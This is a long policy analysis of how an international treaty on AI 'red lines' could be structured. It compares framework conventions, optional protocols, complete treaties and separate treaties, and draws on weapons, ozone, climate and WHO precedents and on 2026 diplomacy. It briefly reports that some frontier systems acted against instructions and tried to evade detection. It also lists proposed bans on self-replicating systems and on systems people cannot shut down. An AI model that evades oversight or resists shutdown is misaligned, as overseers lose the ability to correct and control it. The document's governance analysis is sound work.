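# A framework convention with optional protocols for AI prohibitions

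## What a framework convention is, and which AI prohibitions it would have to hold

A framework convention is a parent treaty that sets common aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves the specific duties to later treaties called protocols. Each protocol has its own parties (the states that have ratified it and must obey it) and its own date of entry into force. If a protocol is optional, a state can belong to the parent treaty for decades without ever accepting the protocol. Governments have used this method since the 1970s, mostly for environmental problems and occasionally for weapons. They have typically done so when they agreed that a problem was serious but could not agree on a remedy.

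Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer candidate. Over the past few years, scientists, campaigners and some heads of government have pressed for international limits on the worst things people might do with AI or build with it. These limits, often called "red lines", fall into two families. A use ban forbids a particular use of AI because it violates human rights; the standard example is a ban on scoring citizens by their behaviour. A frontier-risk prohibition forbids anyone to develop, run or release AI that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One treaty could in principle hold both, with a parent text for the common ground and an optional protocol for each family. How well that would work depends a good deal on how much the two families have in common, which is less than the shared label suggests.

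### Parent treaty first, protocols later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas define framework conventions as "generally multilateral law-making treaties" that work in two steps. The parent treaty leaves obligations and machinery underspecified, and protocols then specify them. "Multilateral" means that many states take part, usually in the hope that nearly all will join. "Law-making" means that each party owes its duties whatever the other parties do, whereas in an interdependent treaty one side's performance depends on the other's.

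The law-making form suits a human rights rule, since a government that scores its citizens is not excused because a neighbour does the same. It is awkward for a prohibition on building a dangerous AI system. A state that gives up such a system will want to be released from the prohibition if a rival builds one, and the drafter would have to write that reciprocity into the protocol explicitly.

According to Villalobos and Maas, a parent treaty normally has three kinds of clause. The first sets the objectives of the whole regime. The second lays down broad commitments, such as a duty to "take measures" or to develop policies toward the objectives. Although vague, these commitments bind the parties from the day the treaty enters into force. The third creates the bodies that keep the process going: a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to take decisions, and a secretariat, which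 handles administration. These standing bodies are the main difference from what lawyers call the piecemeal approach, where states regulate one isolated piece of a problem and make no arrangements for the next agreement.

Drafters can choose which rules go in the parent treaty and which go in protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has detailed rules on moving waste across borders in the parent treaty, because states agreed on them, but its drafters left the harder question of liability to a later protocol. An AI treaty could likewise include one or two uncontroversial bans in the parent text.

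Most protocols are open only to states that have already joined the parent treaty. Under that rule, a government that wanted only the frontier-risk protocol would still have to accept the parent treaty's general duties, including any human rights language that supporters of the other protocol had negotiated into it.

A treaty becomes binding in several steps. Negotiators adopt the text and open it for signature. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join and takes on an obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the treaty's actual duties do not yet apply to it. To ratify, the state completes whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament (in the United States, two thirds of the senators present), and deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary, frequently the UN Secretary-General. A state that missed the signing period can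 accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty binds no state until it reaches its entry-into-force threshold, the number or kind of ratifications that the text requires. After that, it binds only the states that have ratified or acceded.

With a framework convention, states go through this sequence once for the parent and again for every protocol they want.

### Three precedents

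States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in five protocols. Three date from 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The other two cover blinding lasers (1995) and explosive remnants of war (2003).

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer dates from March 1985 and entered into force in September 1988. Its only protocol, the Montreal Protocol, limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Negotiators finished the protocol in September 1987, a year before the convention took effect, and it entered into force in January 1989.

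The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) was adopted in May 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. Its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, was adopted in December 1997 and did not enter into force until February 2005.

### The two families of prohibition

The fullest public list of candidate prohibitions comes with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal that civil society groups launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank, manage it. Three of its examples are plain use bans:

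- social scoring, where an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them accordingly
- mass surveillance with AI
- the use of AI to generate child sexual abuse material

Three others are plain frontier-risk prohibitions:

- developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them
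- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can attack and disrupt critical infrastructure

A use ban prohibits certain uses of a technology but not the technology itself. The same face-matching software can find a missing child or follow a dissident across a city, and only the second use is a breach. The drafter must describe the banned practice well enough that a court or committee will recognise it. A frontier-risk prohibition applies to the system itself, in some cases before anyone has used it, so the drafter needs a property that somebody can measure. Such a property is hard to define. For example, developers already use AI to write code and to produce training data for the next model, and the phrase "significantly improving themselves" does not specify how much of this is too much.

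Unlike a ban on generating child abuse material, the frontier-risk examples also include conditions (without authorisation, uncontrolled, cannot be shut down). The companies' own thresholds are similarly conditional. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a commitment by OpenAI to halt further development of a model above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A protocol based on such conditional limits would be more like a licensing rule than like the ban on blinding lasers.

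The likely offenders also differ. For social scoring and mass surveillance, they are mainly governments, along with the firms that sell them the tools and many small private users. A ban on use therefore often requires a state to restrain itself, and its own courts and police may not object if it doesn't. Only a few developers can build the most capable systems, and the state regulates them, though it may also be proud of a developer and want it to succeed. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point about weapons in November 2026, when he warned that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to weaponise AI.

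The small number of developers helps less once a company publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards, so the number of possible offenders becomes very large.

The families differ most in the evidence available to prove a violation. A social scoring scheme leaves decrees, procurement contracts and rejected applications, and its victims can complain, sue or talk to a journalist. Secret surveillance is harder to prove, but the proof still tends to come from documents and witnesses, which human rights committees have long experience in weighing. A violation of a frontier-risk prohibition may have no victim until a catastrophe occurs. An inspector would want records of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), chip counts, security logs, capability test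 results and employee testimony, nearly all of it on the premises of a company with commercial reasons to keep it private.

Test results may also be unreliable. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

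Some candidate prohibitions don't fit neatly under either rights or catastrophe. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and the World Economic Forum (2025) both separate unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours by AI systems, which is close to the division between rights and catastrophe but not the same. The *Global Call*'s list of uses includes handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, which is clearly a catastrophic risk. It also includes manipulating large populations with AI whose powers of persuasion demonstrably exceed those of human experts. That would harm people's rights, but establishing a breach would require measuring what the system can do.

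The practical way for a treaty to sort such cases is probably by the evidence that the supervisory body (the committee or agency that examines compliance with a protocol) would need. By that test, superhuman persuasion belongs at least partly with the dangerous systems, while social scoring does not. Autonomous weapons are a separate case because states have argued about them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

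### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to have it operating with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel or Turing prize. The signatories do not endorse any particular red line; the organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions together.

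The organisers interpret the deadline much less strictly in their published answers to questions. Their goal for the end of 2026 is a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches them. Most treaties have taken several years to get from an invitation to negotiate to an enforceable agreement.

The campaign outlines a future treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent oversight body. The two families would therefore be on one list under one body, and the organisers have not suggested a separate protocol for each.

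They also report that the same six domains came up in all their workshops: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is weak evidence, because it is a campaign's account of meetings it convened itself. Still, it is odd that the list omits social scoring and mass surveillance, since all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, rejected those two uses in a non-binding 2021 recommendation. Perhaps the participants thought that existing texts, such as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, had already dealt with them.

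At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the group, which included Finland and Norway, asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution.

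Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, raised a specific prohibition two days later, at the Security Council meeting where Bengio spoke. Xinhua reported that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, initiated by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, followed on 9 November 2026. It is a declaration that both governments and companies sign, which an ordinary treaty would not allow. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three main commitments. Signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the non-sensitive results. They will comply with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent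 evaluation. They will also share information about serious incidents, with protected channels for whistleblowers. In addition, developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

That last promise is close to the campaigners' prohibition on systems that nobody can switch off, but worded as a positive duty. The text otherwise contains no prohibitions. It does not mention social scoring, surveillance or human rights, and it has no deadline or supervisory body. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA complained the text lacked teeth.

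Even on the day, governments published different wording on checking compliance. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, as does the Dutch version, but the same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. But support grew quickly, from six governments on the Canadian list to nine on the Dutch list the following day. Two weeks later, according to allAfrica, Macron put the number at 18, with 11 AI leaders.

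Macron gave that figure in a video message to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted on 23 November. Guterres called on member states at the summit to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The elements he named were shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage all this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) summarises the stated purpose of the oversight as keeping humanity in control of the technology.

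Guterres did not specify a treaty, so "framework" here need not mean a framework convention. The list contains no prohibition from either family, although he separately repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concerns investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the year will run out under a successor.

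A year would be a tight but conceivable schedule for a parent treaty, since negotiators wrote the UNFCCC in about fifteen months. It would hardly be enough for two protocols as well, let alone for ratifications. On 23 November, five weeks before the red lines campaign's deadline, the UN Secretary-General was still asking for discussions to start.

No government appears to have proposed the design with two families and a protocol for each. The leaders who spoke in September and the signatories in Paris focused on frontier systems and asked for testing and reporting far more than for bans. The governments that would gain most from a wider agenda may not have stated their positions yet. Guterres told the Bridgetown audience that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

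The United States and China, the two states that matter most for a frontier-risk protocol, have committed to very little. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* adds that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI at their 2026 summit, and that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, and the American vice president, JD Vance, have voiced support for binding international guardrails. The call's organisers have an interest in reading such remarks generously. Support from Vance would be a large change from February 2025, when he warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation and the United States declined to sign the closing statement.

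Neither country was on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories on 10 November. Four American companies were: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI.

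## Deciding between one framework, one complete treaty and separate treaties

Governments have to choose a type of treaty before anyone can draft a definition. One option is a framework convention with a protocol for each family of prohibitions. A complete treaty would put every duty, definition and inspection rule into one text that takes effect as a whole, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Separate treaties would cover rights-violating uses and dangerous systems, with different members and no framework convention linking them.

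A framework makes sense when states share a problem but have not agreed on a remedy and expect to keep negotiating. A complete treaty makes sense when the duties depend on one another. For example, a limit on training AI models does little if nobody tracks the chips. Separate treaties make sense when the problems involve different offenders, different evidence and different groups of willing states. Use bans and frontier-risk prohibitions broadly fit that description, so putting both under one parent treaty needs some justification.

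### The argument for one framework

In 2024, Villalobos and Maas thought that without a common treaty the world might end up with two rival ones. The United States and its allies would agree on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. Countries of the Global South that felt excluded, perhaps coordinated by China, would write another treaty around benefit-sharing and stricter rules on risk. The two sets of rules could then conflict. So far the blocs have not formed quite along those lines. Several US allies were among the early signatories of the Paris Call, but the United States was not.

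A parent treaty could include both blocs because its duties would be vague. Every party would accept general duties to reduce the risks of advanced AI systems and to share their benefits. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states negotiated during the Cold War, is one cited example of a framework that bridged such a divide. The duties would also be a minimum, so a more ambitious government could go further at home.

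According to the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, a standing conference also acts as a commitment. Once it exists, a government has less freedom to pick new negotiating partners for each issue, and smaller states can count on a seat in later talks.

People can control a technology most easily when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Multilateral treaties are also hard to amend, so negotiators who write a detailed AI treaty too early may fix the wrong rules for decades. A framework convention lets them leave the detailed rules to later protocols, when they know more about the technology.

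Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that waiting is risky. They think that some AI risks could be more immediate than climate change, or harder to repair, and they doubt that it is safe to start with broad duties alone. They therefore propose a hybrid, in which the parent treaty would turn prohibitions on which states already converge into specific obligations that bind at once. An existing or new institution would verify compliance from the start. Protocols would cover disputed matters. If states refused full verification, the parent treaty would at least set up a basic system that the conference of the parties could extend without a new protocol. The treaty would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and would make access to markets or to AI benefits depend on compliance.

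The hybrid needs states to agree on what to prohibit, and there is little evidence that they do for frontier systems. Villalobos and Maas suggest candidates that include bans on highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that almost anyone could misuse. They point to General Assembly resolutions in which states endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. But a state can endorse that language without accepting any ban, and companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. A narrow use ban, such as one on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is a better candidate for the parent text. Most of the frontier-risk bans would still have to go into a protocol.

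### The CIGI proposal and its nine protocols

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, set out a broader framework. They wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their parent treaty has three aims, with nine possible protocols distributed among them:

- **Realising and sharing benefits:** access to safe AI tools and skills; the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines; and a fair distribution of the gains.
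- **Reducing global risks:** public safety; concentrations of power in the control of AI; highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought; and military uses.
- **Making decisions inclusively:** legitimate decisions on AI developments that affect everyone; and worldwide reflection on AI that might match human abilities or become sentient.

The protocols on concentrated power and on persuasion come closest to human rights. None of the protocols deals specifically with social scoring or surveillance, which is surprising because the paper's chart of risks includes "hyper-surveillance" and "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The paper also cites a finding that at least 75 countries already use AI surveillance tools. However, the list of protocols is only illustrative, and the paper accepts that separate legal instruments may suit some of the topics better.

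They would negotiate the public safety protocol early because weaponised or uncontrolled AI could kill millions or even billions of people, and this might become possible within a few years or less. Agreement may also be easier here than on other topics, since all societies want to avoid a catastrophe.

The last reason is the weakest, because two governments can both fear a catastrophe and still each want to be ahead. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge strong incentives to break joint commitments. They don't want safety to take precedence over the other aims, and they expect governments to pursue several negotiations in parallel. A core group could adopt the safety protocol first, but the protocol would eventually have to apply everywhere. It would contain all the risk tiers and new agencies.

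In their hybrid, Villalobos and Maas want verification in the parent treaty, whereas Cass-Beggs and colleagues, in their CIGI proposal, suggest that it create little more than a conference of the parties, so that states can agree quickly. The CIGI approach seems better for a treaty with two very different kinds of prohibition, because a single verification body in the parent treaty would need expertise in both police procurement contracts and data centre audits.

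### Stalemate, selective ratification and empty institutions

Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, described a difficulty with the framework method that Villalobos and Maas also raise. If states need a framework convention, they are probably already in a political stalemate. A protocol with specific, enforceable duties will then take long and difficult negotiations, because the convention has postponed the dispute without settling it.

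This is right, but some stalemates are short. In 1985 the United States and the European Community could not agree on how to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, so the Vienna Convention contained no limits. Thirty months later they agreed on the Montreal Protocol. The stalemate also exists whichever type of treaty the drafter prefers, so rejecting a framework does not produce a detailed treaty. Matz-Lück's argument is most useful as a warning that adopting a parent treaty is weak evidence of progress on the prohibitions.

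Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar whom Villalobos and Maas cite, worries that a regime loses its cohesion if states accept some protocols and not others, and attach different reservations (statements that exempt them from parts of the text). An AI framework would carry this risk, because a government could join the parent convention, attend every conference, ratify neither protocol and still present itself as a member of the global AI regime.

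Separate treaties also allow selective ratification, and they lack even a common parent convention. If the use bans and the frontier-risk prohibitions are as different as they look, it does little harm for some states to accept only the use bans. Selective ratification is much more damaging among the states that host the leading AI developers. A frontier-risk protocol that half of those states reject could fail even with a hundred other parties.

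The third worry is that a framework could become what the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls an "empty institution", a body that states create without the power to make or carry out policy. Villalobos and Maas accept that a weak framework could create the illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. They cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions partly to the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. Some governments may also do only the minimum that a vague duty requires.

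A parent treaty is not empty if it contains even one specific ban and has a body that can recognise a breach of it. This hybrid is a better defence of the framework approach than the argument that a vague agreement is still better than none because later conferences can fill the gaps. That argument is unconvincing if the vague agreement takes up the years and the diplomats that a better one would have needed.

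### Complete treaties for dangerous AI

People who think a catastrophe is close tend to find a two-step process too slow. The best-developed alternative is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

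The draft creates an agency with a conference of the parties, a technical secretariat and an executive council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Parties would ban AI training above a fixed amount of compute. Within 120 days of entry into force, they would have to find all their larger clusters of AI chips and move them to sites that the agency monitors. They would also deny non-party states the chips and manufacturing capacity that could lead to superintelligence.

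These duties belong in one text because they support each other. The agency can't check the training limit without monitoring the chips, and few states would accept the limit if states outside the treaty could exceed it. A state that ratifies also knows exactly what its rivals have promised. A complete treaty can still be flexible. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the agency could change some technical limits immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. This partly answers the objection that a detailed treaty fixes the wrong rules for decades.

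The authors say they are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. They advise against states taking smaller steps first and keeping the option of a halt for later, because they think the situation is already out of hand. A framework convention would usually be one of those smaller steps, so the disagreement over whether to start with one is largely about how much time is left and whether governments would sign a full ban today. A framework convention without limits would waste two years if dangerous systems are that close, but a complete treaty would achieve nothing if governments won't accept a ban yet.

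*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic option, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could continue above a compute threshold only if their models, information security and governance were audited. An international network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and have authority to pause development if the risks became unacceptable.

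This needs fewer new institutions than the MIRI draft, since several institutes already exist. The network would still have had a large gap in early 2025, when China had no official national institute, although Scholefield and colleagues note that five Chinese organisations did similar work between them. Their treaty also has some of the flexibility of a framework, because it combines measures that states could take immediately with a structure that can change as research improves.

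Neither design includes use bans. A complete treaty covering both families could not take effect until negotiators had settled social scoring, surveillance and the control of frontier development, so the slowest negotiation would delay the rest. Both teams avoided that problem by choosing a narrow subject.

### How long protocols have taken

The record gives some reason to be impatient with frameworks. The table below includes three environmental frameworks, with years counted from the adoption of the parent treaty. The Cartagena Protocol covers genetically modified organisms, and the Nagoya Protocol covers access to genetic resources and sharing the benefits from them. The Paris Agreement is not formally a protocol, but it serves the same function under the climate convention.

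| Parent treaty and year of adoption | Later agreement | Years until states adopted it | Further years until entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention (ozone), 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| UNFCCC (climate), 1992 | Kyoto Protocol | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| UNFCCC (climate), 1992 | Paris Agreement | 23.6 | 0.9 | 24.5 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | Cartagena Protocol | 7.7 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
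| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1992 | Nagoya Protocol | 18.4 | 4.0 | 22.4 |

Villalobos and Maas instead measure the time from the framework convention's entry into force to the protocol's. That was about ten years for the first biodiversity protocol and eleven for the first climate protocol, but only about four months for the first ozone protocol. This measure understates how long the ozone treaties took, because it leaves out the three and a half years the Vienna Convention took to enter into force.

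The longest totals are also misleading because they include the time taken to reach later agreements. During the 24 years counted for climate, states adopted Kyoto and then negotiated Paris when they wanted a different approach. Nagoya dealt with a different subject from Cartagena. The first protocols took roughly four, eleven and thirteen years, and three cases are far too few for a useful average.

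The table also has no control group. Governments probably choose frameworks for subjects that are already difficult, as Matz-Lück's argument would predict, so the subjects may cause the delays rather than the type of treaty. Separate and complete treaties can also be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear arms on and off for nine years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 1996, has still not entered into force.

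The spread shows that a framework allows fairly quick action but doesn't guarantee it, and that delay can come before or after a protocol is adopted. Ratification delayed the Kyoto Protocol more than negotiation did, while most of the Nagoya Protocol's delay came before adoption.

Even the ozone pace may be too slow for AI. If states met Guterres's one-year target with a parent treaty in November 2027, a frontier-risk protocol would enter into force at that pace in about September 2031.

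States avoided this gap with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by adopting it together with its first three protocols, and all four texts entered into force at the same time. AI negotiators who did the same would lose much of the time to learn that makes a framework attractive, but for the frontier-risk protocol that is probably worthwhile.

### A warning from the WHO Pandemic Agreement

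The World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement shows what can go wrong when negotiators leave the hardest part for later. WHO member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiations that *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes as arduous. They had not settled the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 12 leaves the details to an annex.

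Under the resolution that WHO (2025) published with the agreement, no state can sign until the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, has adopted the annex. After that, the agreement needs 60 ratifications, according to IISD's *WHO member states adopt pandemic agreement*.

Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026, which gave them another year. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) reported fresh doubt about when the treaty could take effect. In July, the Africa Group and the European Union presented rival models (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026). Both included legally binding contracts and a laboratory network that WHO would coordinate. They differed on where to keep the samples and data, the conditions for sharing them, and when the duty to share benefits should begin.

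By September, one of the accord's original architects was warning about the consequences of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits in the November round, as quoted in News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The official target for adopting the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A special session could adopt it sooner, but Buder reports that people close to the talks thought this unlikely. As of early December 2026, more than eighteen months after its adoption, the agreement is still not open for signature.

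The agreement has an article on protocols, so its drafters could have put the disputed terms in an optional protocol. They probably chose an annex because an optional protocol would have let countries with large drug manufacturers join the main agreement without accepting the duty to share benefits. The annex prevents this, but it also means that a dispute over one article delays all the others.

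Negotiators of an AI treaty could easily repeat this. Governments that care most about surveillance, or about access to AI, may refuse to open the parent treaty for signature until the protocol they want is ready. A dispute over police use of face recognition could then delay the rules on dangerous systems, or the reverse. To avoid this, negotiators have to open the parent treaty without waiting for either protocol.

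### The case for separate treaties

Proposals for large treaties also leave room for separate ones. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do so for some of their nine topics, and the MIRI draft expects that several treaties would cover its contents in practice, citing nuclear weapons as the precedent. States approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. No parent treaty connected these agreements, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty still gave the agency new inspection work. Separate treaties can therefore share an institution if a later text assigns it a role.

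Separate treaties also let the states that matter most move first. Scholefield and colleagues report that some proposals describe a treaty between two states as more feasible in the short term, and that the campaign group PauseAI would start with the United States and China. A two-state treaty makes reciprocity simple, since each side can leave if the other cheats. The two governments could conclude it without accepting a text on social scoring, and countries that want to ban social scoring would not have to weaken their own treaty to keep the two powers involved.

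Separate treaties would risk the fragmentation that Villalobos and Maas fear, and countries would lose the chance to trade concessions between issues. Under one framework, a country without any leading AI developer could support frontier limits in exchange for rights protections or a share of the benefits. That offer has value only if the frontier powers need the country's help. They would need some help because the supply chain for AI hardware is global and verification would require cooperation well beyond the United States and China, but they would not need it equally from all 193 UN members.

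Some researchers think governments can't conclude any of these treaties in the near future. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals to rely instead on declarations, technical standards and existing organisations, which might help governments reach binding agreements later.

### A decision test

A drafter can get most of the way to a choice with four questions.

1. **Does the duty fail if an important state stays out or joins late?** If it does, write it in one complete text together with its verification rules. Most frontier-risk prohibitions belong here. The text can be a separate treaty or a protocol, but it should not leave its central limits for another negotiation.
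2. **Do the supporters of one set of prohibitions need anything from the supporters of the other?** If they don't, write separate treaties. For AI the answer is uncertain, because the governments most likely to want use bans have not said what they would offer in return.
3. **Can states agree now on at least one specific ban for the parent treaty, with a breach that an outside body could recognise?** If they can't, a declaration would be cheaper and less misleading than an empty framework. A ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material is the likeliest to pass.
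4. **Could the parent open for signature, enter into force and do useful work if one protocol failed?** If it couldn't, redraft it until it can, or split the treaty.

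## Choosing a forum and a rule for adopting protocols

If the parent treaty opens for signature before its protocols are ready, some body has to adopt the protocols later, and that body's decision rule determines whether one reluctant government can block them. Drafters settle much of this when they choose a forum, because a protocol added to an existing convention inherits that convention's membership, procedures and poor working practices.

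### What adoption does

Adoption settles a treaty's wording, but a state is not bound until it ratifies the treaty. A new protocol normally needs three decisions to be adopted. States first agree on a mandate, which sets out what a negotiating group must produce and by when. The group then agrees on a draft, and a conference of states adopts it. Under consensus, any one state can block any of these decisions. The mandate is usually the easiest to block, because there is no text yet to defend.

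In a consensus decision, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent and later decline to ratify it. Adoption by vote usually requires two thirds of the states present and voting, so abstentions don't count. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for making treaties, makes two thirds the default at an international conference, but the states there can choose another rule by the same majority.

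A state outvoted on an optional protocol has to accept that a text it dislikes exists, but it can avoid any duties under that text by not ratifying it. The case for letting states veto the adoption of such protocols is therefore fairly weak.

A better argument for consensus is that it forces the majority to bargain with the states whose participation matters most. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted by consensus, but none of them belongs to the landmine treaty, which other states negotiated under a voting rule. The comparison is imperfect because mines were in wide military use and blinding lasers were not. Still, a drafter who wants the major AI powers to join should take the argument seriously.

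### The rules in three conventions

Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets any party propose a protocol on a type of weapon that existing protocols do not cover. A conference may then agree on new protocols, which "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". The article does not mention consensus, but states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, and its parties have made decisions that way ever since. Drafters who copy this wording into an AI treaty could give every party a veto without discussing whether to do so.

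The ozone convention's often-cited fallback majorities are in Article 9, which covers amendments. The parties must first try for consensus. If "all efforts at consensus have been exhausted", three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to the convention, and two thirds of a protocol's parties can adopt one to that protocol. For new protocols, Article 8 provides only that the conference of the parties "may at a meeting adopt protocols", with six months' notice of the text. The conference's rules of procedure set the majority, which is two thirds for matters of substance.

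A separate diplomatic conference adopted the Montreal Protocol before the convention was in force, so this rule wasn't needed. The ozone parties have settled nearly everything by consensus since then. The fallback is still useful, because a government bargains differently if it knows that the others can eventually vote.

The climate convention has almost the same article on protocols as the ozone convention. It also required the first conference of the parties to agree by consensus on rules of procedure, including a voting rule. The conference failed to do so in 1995 because oil-exporting states wanted protocols to require consensus, while other governments wanted a majority to be enough. The disputed provision, draft rule 42, is still in square brackets, which mark wording that the parties have not agreed on, and every conference since has applied the draft rules without it. The parties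 cannot vote without a voting rule, so they have worked by consensus for three decades, although they never agreed to adopt it as their rule.

They have also disagreed about what consensus means. At Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of states kept the conference from adopting the accord the major powers had negotiated. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair adopted a package over Bolivia's objection and ruled that consensus does not give one country a veto. The chair at Doha in 2012 similarly overrode Russia's objection. Russia responded in June 2013 by refusing to accept the agenda of one of the convention's permanent bodies, which lost its whole two-week session. Papua New Guinea and Mexico had already proposed an amendment to allow voting as a last resort, but the parties did not adopt it.

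The parent treaty of an AI convention should include the voting rule and specify the majority required. States find it easier to accept a majority rule before they know which votes they would lose. If the treaty enters into force without a rule, governments that benefit from its absence can block its adoption.

### The weapons convention's record

The weapons convention's best result under consensus is probably the October 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely, and the United States had dropped its opposition only weeks earlier. This is an encouraging precedent for prohibiting a dangerous AI system before anyone builds it, but blinding lasers were a minor weapon with few uses that other weapons could not serve, and governments do not see frontier AI as minor or replaceable.

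In May 1996 the parties tightened the protocol on mines but still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. Governments that wanted a complete ban gave up on the convention. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

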